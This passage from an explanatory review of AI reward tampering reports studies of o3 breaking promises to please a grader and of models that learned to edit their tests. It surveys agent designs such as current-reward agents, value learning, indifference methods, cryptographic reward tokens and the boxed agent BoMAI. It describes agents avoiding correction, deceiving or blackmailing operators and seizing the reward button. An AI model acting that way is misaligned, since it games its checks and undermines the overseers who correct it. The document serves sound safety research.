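A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Percentages can't move far when they start near 0 or 100, so for most comparisons the researchers replace each rate $R$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$.

In a test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy, they said that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants finished tasks.

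| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finished tasks | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in capability training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in capability training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. So documents about a grader that rewards finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it far more honest. The model may already have assumed that graders reward finished work. The gap between the two copies also widened in the test with falsified logs.

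Højmark and colleagues found the same trend, averaged over 14 tests, in harmless matters of programming style. The model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the conflict was between two of these others, without the grader, its behaviour changed much less over training. This counts against the idea that later versions simply respond more strongly to whatever they read. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

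To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. It failed mainly on the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers give several possible reasons, including that the original model already leaned that way.

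They also applied the method to the two Redwood models that had learned to edit their tests. The average gap in favour of the grader on one point of style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so this is some evidence that learning to tamper with one kind of scorer made the models favour graders more in general. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more of a reward-seeker than Kimi K2.5.

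The evidence that the tendency grows with training is limited because it comes from one training run at one company, where several of the researchers work. The tasks were short, and the o3 versions lacked the safety training that the released model received. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers considered other explanations, including that later versions absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and found that none accounted for the results.

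Even if the method works perfectly, it measures only a model's tendency to satisfy the grader on the current task. A model could break a promise in order to satisfy that grader, yet do nothing to secure reward on later tasks. To test whether a model also seeks future reward, an experiment would have to let it give up some reward now for more later, and none of these experiments did.

Models may sometimes track graders without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite reports by the AI company Anthropic on its own models. In about 5% of the sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where it had written nothing about one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so it had apparently been using that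 representation to earn reward.

These findings make it harder to explain all of the behavior as habit, though habits probably still account for some of it. One commenter on *models may behave differently in graded episodes* suggests that the type of grader matters. If a model can easily predict what earns reward, as with a set of unit tests, it may pursue that reward single-mindedly. If the grader applies a long list of criteria to realistic work, prediction is harder, and doing what the user wants may be the easiest way to score well. On this view, the same training method could produce a model that is helpful on some tasks and cheats persistently on others.

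## Designs that judge plans by something other than future reward

Penalties make a failed attempt to seize the button worse for the agent, and locks make success less likely, but a successful attempt still brings the full reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for ways to build an agent that would gain nothing from tampering even if it succeeded. Such an agent may correctly predict that holding down the button would maximize its reward, but it doesn't choose between plans by the reward it expects to receive.

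### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Their main example is a gridworld, a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds, and the designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. Two numbers, the rock parameter and the diamond parameter, make up the reward function. At each step the agent receives

$$R_t=\theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta^{\text{rock}}_t\times(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

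The parameters start reversed, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. A user stands on one square and corrects both parameters when the agent visits. Each parameter also has its own square, and stepping on it flips the parameter between −1 and +1. The designers assume that the agent will neither avoid the user nor step on the parameter squares.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. Write $\theta_t$ for the reward function in force at step $t$, and $R(S_t;\theta)$ for the reward that a function $\theta$ gives to the board at that step. A standard agent that is choosing at step $k$ maximizes

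$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\theta_t)\right].$$

The other designs keep this formula and change the $\theta$ in it:

| Agent | Reward function that scores step $t$ | What the agent does | Intended reward per step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $\theta_t$, the one in force at that step | Sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything | −1 |
| Current-reward, foresees changes | $\theta_k$, the one in force now | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | −2 |
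| Current-reward, ignores changes | $\theta_k$, the one in force now | Accepts the user's correction and collects the diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | $\theta_*$, the intended one, which the agent has to infer | Goes to the user to learn it, then collects the diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual | $\tilde\theta_t$, the one that would be in force if the agent had followed a safe policy | Collects the diamond | 1 |

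The standard agent ends up with an observed reward of 3 per step, while the designers would rather it had left the board alone.

### Paths from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to work out which agents have a reason to tamper. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond nodes are the rewards it maximizes, and round nodes are everything else. A solid arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

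An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise its reward. In a diagram of the agent, whatever it has such a goal for must lie on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. In the standard agent's diagram, the path $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$ represents pushing the diamond, which changes the reward by changing the board. The path $A_1\to\theta_2\to R_2$ represents stepping on a parameter square, which changes the reward by changing the reward function. The designers want the agent to use the path through the board, so the remedy is to redesign the agent to remove the path through the reward function.

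If the arrows are right, a missing path proves that the agent has no such goal, but an existing path shows only that it could have one, because the effect may be zero. For example, if the reward function already gave every state the maximum reward, the arrows would still be there but the agent would have no reason to change anything.

### Scoring plans by today's reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem. In 2007 he described "Gödel machines", agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes their reward. His solution was to have the agent evaluate every imagined future with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The function $\theta_k$ is already in place when the agent chooses at step $k$, so the choice cannot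 affect it.

An apricot robot of this kind would imagine itself leaning on the button, see that the plate in that future is empty, and score that future 0. To do this, it must be able to apply its reward function to situations that haven't happened. A person with a button can't provide such a function, since they press only for what they see. The designers would first have to train a reward model on the person's presses and let the robot use it while planning.

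If the reward function changes, the agent's plans change with it. The agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after the reward function is corrected, several more pushing them out. This is called time-inconsistency, and an agent may or may not take it into account.

A "TI-considering" agent, in the paper's term, foresees that visiting the user will turn its later self into a diamond collector. That outcome is bad by its present reward function, so it stays away from the user and leaves the parameters alone. Its diagram has a path $A_1\to\theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$, on which the agent influences its future reward function in order to influence its future actions. It is like the robot that hides from the engineer because it counts pears as apricots. By the designers' standard, it does even worse than the standard agent.

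A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though it will keep choosing actions by $\theta_k$ for the rest of the run, so it has no reason to avoid the user, who stands on its route to the rocks. The user corrects it as it passes, and it then pursues diamonds. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that people can safely interrupt.

This agent accepts correction but doesn't seek it. If the user stood in a far corner, it would presumably collect the rocks and never go there. It also wouldn't make a detour to avoid stepping on a parameter square by accident. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Letting the user change it seems much more important for a system whose first reward function is probably wrong.

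These conclusions rest on assumptions about the reward function:

- It is **private**, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is **state-based**, meaning that it scores what happens in the world and not what the reward function will be at the time.
- It is **uninformative**, meaning that it tells the agent nothing about how the world will develop.

Under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent has no goal for its reward function except to preserve it, and the first two are enough for a TI-ignoring agent to have no goal for it at all. Each assumption can fail in practice. If other agents could read the reward function and would cooperate only with an agent that had a certain kind, the agent would have a reason to change its function to gain their cooperation. A TI-considering agent might also change its function to see how the user reacts, if the reaction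 would reveal something useful.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested a current-reward agent on a similar board, borrowed from a puzzle game in which the player can push the words that state the rules. The initial rule rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word "reward" so that rocks counted instead, and it earned more observed reward than the current-reward agent. The current-reward agent left the words alone and collected many more diamonds. It had separate value functions for rocks and diamonds, and it followed whichever one matched the rule in force. This is easy with two possible goals but much harder when the goal is "a useful answer".

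### Learning what the user wants

A current-reward agent is only as good as its latest reward function. An alternative is to make the intended reward the objective and let the agent work out what it is. Daniel Dewey proposed a version of this in "Learning What to Value" (2011). According to LessWrong's *value learning*, he wanted to give an agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability, instead of a single one. A utility function is a rule the agent uses to value outcomes itself, so it doesn't need to receive a reward from outside.

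According to *Embedded Agency*, an advanced reinforcement learning agent works against each trick people try to stop it from wireheading, but the problem disappears if the agent instead applies its own utility function to what it observes. It is still hard to specify how the agent should learn the right function, and the agent might give people a drug if that made its job easier.

The best-known formal version is *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour. In the cooperative form, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameters that determine it. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though neither teaching nor learning is written into the objective.

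The gridworld shows why the robot has a reason to visit the user. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want only diamonds or only rocks. Anything it puts in the goal area without visiting the user is then worth 0 per step on average. If it visits the user first, it will get 1 per step in one case and 2 in the other, or 1.5 on average, which makes the detour worthwhile.

A programmer can easily lose this by mistake. If the agent scores every imagined future by averaging over its present uncertainty, every future scores 0 and the visit gains nothing. Everitt and colleagues warn that this turns the agent into a TI-ignoring one. The program has to work out what the agent would have learned along the way in each imagined future.

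The safety claim for direct learning depends on adapted versions of the three assumptions. The data the user gives the agent must affect the world only through the agent, must reveal nothing about how the world works, and must not enter into the reward. Then every path from the data to the reward passes through the agent's later decisions, so the data are useful to the agent only as information. If a second, untrustworthy source were on the board, a direct learner that had information that it was untrustworthy would disregard it.

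An agent's drive to gather information can itself be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. The intended reward probably penalizes this heavily, but the agent would have to know that before it started asking. The agent could also decide that it knows better than the user and ignore a correction, which is a serious problem unless the correction is mistaken.

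How well the agent makes that judgement depends on its likelihood function, which gives the probability of each action the user might take for each thing the user might want. The agent can't learn this function from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to write the function by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest assuming that the user takes better actions more often, roughly as raters do in the Bradley–Terry model. This assumption fits a user who is trying to get apricots onto a plate, but not one whom the robot has threatened.

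*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u$ can still end up maximizing reward if its beliefs are slightly inconsistent. The agent has beliefs $B$ about which state $s$ and reward $r$ will follow an action $a$, and separate beliefs $C$ about which utility function is right. Suppose it presses the button beside an empty plate and receives a reward of 1. It then discards every utility function that gives this state any other value, and so concludes that the state is worth 1. The same happens with any other reward, so the value the agent expects from an action always equals the reward it expects, which is what a standard agent maximizes.

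Their remedy is to allow only actions after which the two sets of beliefs agree on how probable each reward is. If the agent leans on the button, $B$ might assign a probability of 0.99 to a reward of 1, since the agent knows how buttons work. Suppose that in $C$, utility functions that value an empty plate with an arm on the button at 1 have a total probability of only 30%. The two then disagree, so the agent may not lean on the button. The designers don't have to list forbidden tricks. The agent can still learn, because the rule constrains only what it expects to find. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

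The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and the paper does not settle how to choose $C$ so that it reliably agrees with $B$ when nothing is wrong. The paper also assumes that reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts it, so the rule offers no protection from a presser who makes mistakes.

### Steering one's own lessons

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may prefer to learn an easy one. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) pointed out that an agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. He solved the problem for agents that assign probabilities to utility functions, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to build general agents of that type.

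*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the later theory with the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Being a banker is worth 10 by a banker's standard, and being a doctor is worth 1 by a doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

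A riggable process can lead to choices that are bad by every standard involved. Suppose the father is in the next room, and reaching the mother takes a journey that reduces the reward by 2 whatever the child becomes. The child travels to the mother, because $10-2=8$ is more than 1. But the child would have been better off without the journey, whether as a banker or as a doctor.

Now suppose the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know what they agree on. Asking either parent only reveals a fact that was already settled. This process is uninfluenceable, meaning the goal depends on the world and not on what the learner does. Designers should want this, because learning the goal then works like learning any other fact.

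A weaker condition, that the process be unriggable, is not enough. A process is unriggable if no policy changes the goal the agent expects to end up with on average. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent should then try to win for its own side. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it gets its reward when the other side wins. The chance that its goal will be a white victory is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is far easier than winning one.

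### What a safe policy would have taught

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by judging the agent's actions according to what it would have learned if it had behaved differently. They choose a safe policy that gives the agent little influence over the user. The agent predicts which reward function that policy would have led to, and uses that function to judge its actual actions. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds. Threatening the user gains the agent nothing, because a threat doesn't change what the agent would have learned under the safe policy.

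This avoids the handwritten likelihood if the agent can learn how people come to make corrections and if that process works the same way in both histories. Armstrong's theorem still allows the agent to speed up its learning in undesirable ways. The imagined history may also leave out rules that people add in response to what the agent actually does. Suppose a robot breaks a window and the user then adds a rule against breaking windows. Under the safe policy, no window would have broken and the user would not have added the rule, so the robot might ignore the rule.

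Armstrong had used the same device, among others, in what he called indifference methods. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later works at the bar, where it gets reward for serving people who wear one. It therefore gives everybody a wristband. The fix rewards it for serving those who *would* have a wristband if it had checked every customer's identity card, though it never has to check them all. Handing out extra wristbands no longer affects its reward at the bar, so it serves the people it believes to be adults.

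A different fix relies on people checking one customer in a hundred at random. If the designers hold the robot's reward constant for the other 99, only the checked customer can affect its plans. The robot then behaves exactly as if it believed that people would check everyone, provided it can't influence whom they choose.

Indifference methods can also make an agent accept a new goal. Suppose an apricot robot expects 50 more units of reward if it carries on with apricots, and 20 if its owners switch it to pears. If they switch it, they also give it a one-off reward of 30 units. It expects 50 units either way, so it has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. The designers need to be able to calculate how much reward the agent expects, but they don't need to understand the reward function.

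But indifference is easily lost. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward from its own code. They also hope for an agent that goes beyond indifference and actively helps people to correct it.

### Learned rewards that confuse means with ends

An agent that can't tamper with its learning process may still learn the wrong thing from an honest person. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream.

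Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that this confusion can be disastrous, even though one might expect an agent that values the means to at least do what a person would do on the way to the end. In the example, a shop opens on average once every 100 steps. When it opens, the agent can join a queue, which gives a reward of −1, and on the next step it can collect a prize worth 100. It then has to wait for the shop to open again. The agent can also stay in the queue and never collect the prize.

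Under the true rewards, the best policy is to collect the prize every time, for an average of $(100-1)/102\approx0.97$ per step. Suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives queuing +5 instead of −1, because people approve of an agent that is about to get the prize. Under the learned reward, collecting prizes then earns about 1.03 per step, while standing in the queue earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays in the queue forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

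The usual way of learning from comparisons produces this error. It assumes that a rater who compares two short clips of behaviour adds up the rewards within each clip. A sensible rater also considers where each clip ends, and prefers the one that leaves the agent better placed. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, the rater judges a clip by

$$\text{rewards within the clip}+\text{value of the state it ends in}.$$

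If the clips show single moves from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward provably equals the *value* of each state, apart from a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) similarly criticizes inverse reinforcement learning for recording which outcomes people value but not why.

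The theorems about harm apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar harm wherever the real payoff is rare and some step on the way to it is easy to repeat, but they haven't proved this. None of the designs in the gridworld would help, because an agent with no interest in tampering can still keep repeating the easy step instead of going on to the payoff.

### When the agent can fool its own camera

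So far the reward function's input has been the board itself. In another version of the gridworld, Everitt and colleagues limit that input to a view of the four squares above and to the right of the agent. Two special squares add a fake diamond or a fake rock to the view. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and then moves so that the view covers the goal area. Scoring plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because the agent falsifies the function's input and leaves the function unchanged.

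One remedy is to make the reward function depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. It could then give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right until it has pushed the diamond into place, and stops. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. However, a designer who could write this function could usually program the policy directly.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* offers the more promising remedy. Hibbard noticed that he cared about his dogs while they were out of sight. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged how happy they were from that belief. His proposed agent learns a model of the world from its observations, then computes utility from the state of the model. The agent has no reason to falsify its observations, because doing so would only make the model less accurate.

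He worked through an example with three hidden on/off variables that follow a regular cycle, except for a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of them, and its utility depends on matching the third. It could overwrite its own observations at any time, but then it would not see when the cycle slips. After 70 steps without looking, there is about an even chance that the cycle has slipped at least once, so the agent leaves its observations alone to keep its guesses from getting worse.

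As Hibbard says, this is a demonstration by example, not a general proof. In a world with no slips, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep looking. His approach also requires the designers to describe what they value before they know what the agent's model will look like. They might write "1 when John Smith is healthy", and the agent would have to find John Smith and his health among the structures it has learned.

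Everitt and colleagues call these belief-based rewards and note that they can fail if the agent's model changes how it stores beliefs. One version might store 90% confidence in an outcome as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function trained to interpret the old version would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its model, but one that ignores future changes does not. In either case, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward for beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent must also sometimes be able to observe whether it has done the task.

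### Putting a goal into a trained network

All of these designs assume that somebody can specify what the agent maximizes. This is possible for a planner with separate parts for predicting futures, scoring them and searching for the best one, but a large trained network has no obvious place to insert a new objective. Everitt and Hutter make a similar point about handwritten utility functions, which have to work with the agent's internal representation of the world and are very hard to write if nobody can interpret that representation.

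Developers could instead train a network to behave like one of these agents. But this again raises Turner's question of what training on reward instils, since a network whose only goal was its trainers' approval could be mistaken for a current-reward planner. Everitt and colleagues say they address only "outer alignment", which is whether the training objective is good. Inner alignment, which is whether the trained system adopts that objective, is a separate problem.

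The designs have had little testing outside small simulations. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues still called practical, scalable algorithms an important next step. They expected most model-based algorithms to be fairly easy to convert into current-reward agents, but expected model-free ones, which include the methods behind today's chatbots, to be harder. Both kinds of uninfluenceable learning can also need a lot of computing power, because the agent has to simulate what it would learn in each possible future or would have learned in a different past.

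Parts of these ideas are widely used. Developers train chatbots on reward models, which infer what people want from their choices. But a chatbot trained this way is not a direct learner in the gridworld's sense. The reward model gives it a score to earn during training, and the method doesn't make it track its uncertainty about people's wishes or plan to reduce that uncertainty. AlphaZero is in some ways closer to a current-reward agent, since its search can apply the fixed rules of Go to positions that haven't occurred. But its success doesn't test the design, because Go offers no way to tamper with the reward.

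## Guarding the button and limiting the pursuit of reward

Nobody yet knows how to put a chosen objective into a large trained network, so designers may have to work with a system whose objective is to get reward, or to get somebody to press the button. They can still make it harder for the system to take control of the button, or ensure that it would gain little by doing so.

### Locks and secret numbers

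A lock on the button and good security on the computer protect the later steps, from the button to the reward number. But the person pressing the button can still mistake wax for fruit or give in to a threat. Hiding the button removes an obvious target, but Byrnes expects the system to then learn to appear to do the task.

Bostrom looked for a reward that would be hard to steal. *Reward button alignment* quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which he imagines an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever presses a certain red button in a bunker. The button could be an unwired lump of Play-Doh, because the AI's goal is to prevent the press itself. The AI will cooperate as long as it believes that rebelling would make a press more likely.

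He also suggests rewarding an AI with "cryptographic reward tokens", secret numbers that designers generate before they create the AI. The designers build the AI to value receiving these numbers, which it can't get by tampering with its own inputs. People hand out the numbers at a steady rate and destroy the rest if the AI tries to seize them.

Bostrom would make each token worth far less to the AI than the one before. The next token supplies 99% of all the value still to come, the one after it 99% of what is left, and so on, which works like a discount factor of 0.01 per token. Suppose that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token and that defecting carries at least a 2% risk. If everything still to come is worth 1, the next token alone makes cooperation worth more than

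$$0.99\times0.99=0.9801.$$

Defecting is worth at most 0.98 if an AI that loses the next token also loses the later ones. The margin is tiny, but it doesn't shrink however many tokens the AI could steal, because all the later tokens together are worth only 0.01.

Bostrom saw several ways this scheme could fail. The AI might expect its operator to change their mind, raise the standard, fall ill or fail to notice good work. If it puts the total risk of not receiving its tokens at 5%, stealing them with a 3% risk of failure would look better. The scheme also assumes that people can tell whether the AI has served their interests. Byrnes adds that nobody now expects to hand an AI a final goal directly, though he thinks designers could train a model-based system to want the tokens.

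People could also divide control of the tokens so that releasing one requires, say, any three of five keyholders, and threatening one person isn't enough. Byrnes considers even this only slightly better than a button on a wall. A good cipher might resist a very capable system, but the keyholders have much the same weaknesses as someone who presses a reward button.

### Working for presses

Byrnes calls his own arrangement "a terrible plan", and he analyses it partly because he expects people to be tempted by it. An AI that wants its button pressed could do a great deal of useful work before the plan fails.

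In his example, he gives the AI a bank account with \$100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw \$1 billion. He will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing, and he alone will decide whether the AI did anything improper, so it should ask him about doubtful cases in advance. He needs competent lawyers and accountants, but he doesn't need to understand how the AI made the money. The year's wait gives the police and the public time to discover anything the lawyers and accountants missed.

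The AI must believe the promise to press the button and want only that reward. It must also be unable to brainwash the person who holds the button, steal it, kidnap his children or send copies of itself across the internet. Byrnes admits that an AI that can make \$1 billion by itself could probably do some of these things too, and suggests a smaller job, such as writing a successful app.

The year's delay creates a further difficulty. A system that discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 a month would value a press two years away at only about 0.08 of a press today, so it might not pursue the project. To get longer jobs done, people need to give the system a longer horizon, which makes taking the button more attractive.

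Byrnes expects the arrangement to end once the AI can manipulate people or seize the button. It might then force people to press the button, drug them until they wanted to, or build a robot to do it. It might also "domesticate" humanity into a species of enthusiastic button pressers. He thinks it would probably want to kill most or all people if it could, because people can destroy buttons.

He also worries that controlling an AI this way could be cruel, like getting a person addicted to a drug and offering it only in return for obedience, because he expects AIs built somewhat like human brains to be conscious. He is less sure the comparison holds if designers could make the AI want presses without suffering when none came.

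### Asking for a better plan

The arrangement might need to last only long enough for the AI to invent a better one. People could ask it for a plan to align more powerful systems and promise to press the button if they like the answer.

One problem is that people will press the button when a plan convinces them, whether or not it works. Experts already disagree about which plans are good. Byrnes gives the example of Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and says that outsiders have great difficulty telling who is right. An accountant can check whether a bank account holds a billion dollars, but there is no similar way to check a plan for controlling future systems.

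Debate between two copies of the AI might help. One copy proposes a plan, the other attacks it, and people press the button of whichever copy is more convincing. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doesn't expect it to work. Both copies would gain from controlling the buttons, so they have a reason to cooperate against the people judging them. He also thinks solving the alignment problem and explaining the solution is harder than persuading someone to connect the AI to the internet.

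The arrangement's value depends on that comparison, which is a guess about two abilities that nobody has measured. If a system became good at alignment research well before it became good at manipulation, the arrangement would be useful for a time, and security measures could extend that time.

One commenter was more hopeful about systems that seek reward, at least for an intermediate stage, because training a system to want reward might make it less likely to scheme for some long-term goal. The commenter also imagined making the system care only about reward in the current episode, which would reduce its interest in seizing the reward process.

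### A sealed room

Shortening the horizon from 1,000 days to 10 in the earlier example raised the chance of success that an attempt needs from 0.09 to 0.86. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to remove the incentive altogether, with an agent they call BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes the set-up, which works as follows:

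1. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator.
2. At each step it prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1.
3. An episode lasts $m$ steps. No information can leave the room while the door is closed.
4. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer first ends the episode and enters a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
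5. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it, which locks the door again.

BoMAI chooses its policy $\pi$ in episode $i$ to maximize the reward of that episode alone:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}\left[r_{i,0}+r_{i,1}+\dots+r_{i,m-1}\right].$$

Here $\hat\nu$ is the model of the world that BoMAI considers most probable. Any plan that involves the outside world has to wait until the operator leaves, and by then BoMAI has received every reward it was trying to get. It might know how to take over the world, but doing so would not increase its total reward.

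This argument fails if BoMAI is wrong about where its reward comes from. It might suppose that its real reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory. As with the box and the camera, BoMAI can't rule this out from its past rewards if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore bias BoMAI against such ideas. Each of its world-models has only $\ell$ cells of memory for predicting what happens during an episode, but unlimited memory for what happens between episodes. The model's starting probability is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1.

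A model in which only events in the room affect the current rewards doesn't have to simulate the outside world until the door opens. If outside events also affect those rewards, the model has to track them, which should take more memory. With $\beta=0.1$, ten extra memory cells make a model ten billion times less likely at the start.

The safety theorem calls a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. It says that

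$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P\left(\text{from some episode on, BoMAI plans only with benign models}\right)=1.$$

In the proof, experience eventually rules out inaccurate models, and a severe enough memory penalty probably rules out models that need more memory than the true one. If every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one, only benign models remain.

Most of the argument depends on that "if", which is an assumption. The evidence offered is that more successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments. This fits the general idea but is weak evidence about models of a sealed room and the planet around it. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among BoMAI's models and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

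The guarantee covers only the long run, and the argument for the early episodes is informal. BoMAI should soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes, can teach it this. BoMAI calls on the mentor less and less, and under a separate theorem it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

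Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. Even a practical version couldn't browse the web, run a company or drive a robot around a house, because it would be sealed off. It would be useful mainly when a person can carry the question into a room and the answer back out.

### The operator inside the room

The room protects the outside world from the agent, but the operator inside is still exposed to it. BoMAI gets reward for whatever convinces the operator, so it has a reason to be correct only where the operator can tell whether it is. It also loses its remaining rewards if the operator opens the door early, which gives it a reason to keep the operator in the room.

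Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter accept that BoMAI may deceive the operator, but think people can fix this by trial and error. If a solution turns out to be faulty, the operators start a new episode knowing more and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. BoMAI gains nothing by defending its earlier lie, since the rewards for that lie are already in the past.

They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause a disaster outside the room unless it gets a high reward, and its reward wouldn't depend on whether the disaster then happened. But it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. BoMAI therefore couldn't easily make a credible threat.

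This reply works against a threat the operator recognizes, but it is weaker against a harmful answer that the operator mistakes for a good one. People will presumably act on BoMAI's answers, since that is why they would build it. A convincing but mistaken design for a vaccine or a power grid could do great damage even if BoMAI had no plan to seize control. BoMAI has no reason to cause such damage, but it also has no reason to prevent it unless the operator would notice the fault before giving the reward.

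According to the theorem, BoMAI has less incentive to influence the outside world as it comes to understand the world better. But greater capability can also make it more persuasive, which makes the operator's reward less reliable.

### Asking about an action the system did not take

When a robot leans on its reward button, ordinary training makes it more likely to lean on the button again. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) describes a way to prevent this by separating the action the system takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the presser about the other. The presser's answer changes only the probability of the second action.

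Suppose the apricot robot is equally likely to work or to lean on the button. The presser approves of working at 0.8 and of leaning at 0. While the robot leans on the button, though, the computer records 1 whatever the presser thinks:

| What the robot does | Recorded approval when it asks about working | Recorded approval when it asks about leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.8 | 0 |
| Leans on the button | 1 | 1 |
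| Average | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With ordinary feedback, the robot learns only about the action it takes, so it compares 0.8 for working with 1 for leaning and learns to lean. With decoupled feedback, it compares 0.9 for working with 0.5 for leaning and learns to work. Leaning still corrupts the record, but it raises the averages for both actions.

The same thing happens in the REINFORCE update. Let $A$ be the action taken, $Q$ the action asked about, $h(Q)$ the presser's honest approval, and $c(A)$ whatever tampering adds to the number. Since the system draws $A$ and $Q$ independently, the average update is proportional to

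$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(Q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Q)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[c(A)\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Q)\right].$$

The last expectation is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions still add up to 1 after any change. Tampering therefore doesn't change the average update, although it makes individual updates noisier.

In the same year, Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world for testing such methods. Feedback passes through blocks inside the world, and an agent that pushes a block changes the feedback that the learning procedure receives. Ordinary agents learned to interfere with the blocks, while decoupled approval largely kept agents on the task. This shows that the method works with neural networks, but the agents were simple by current standards and had no presser to persuade.

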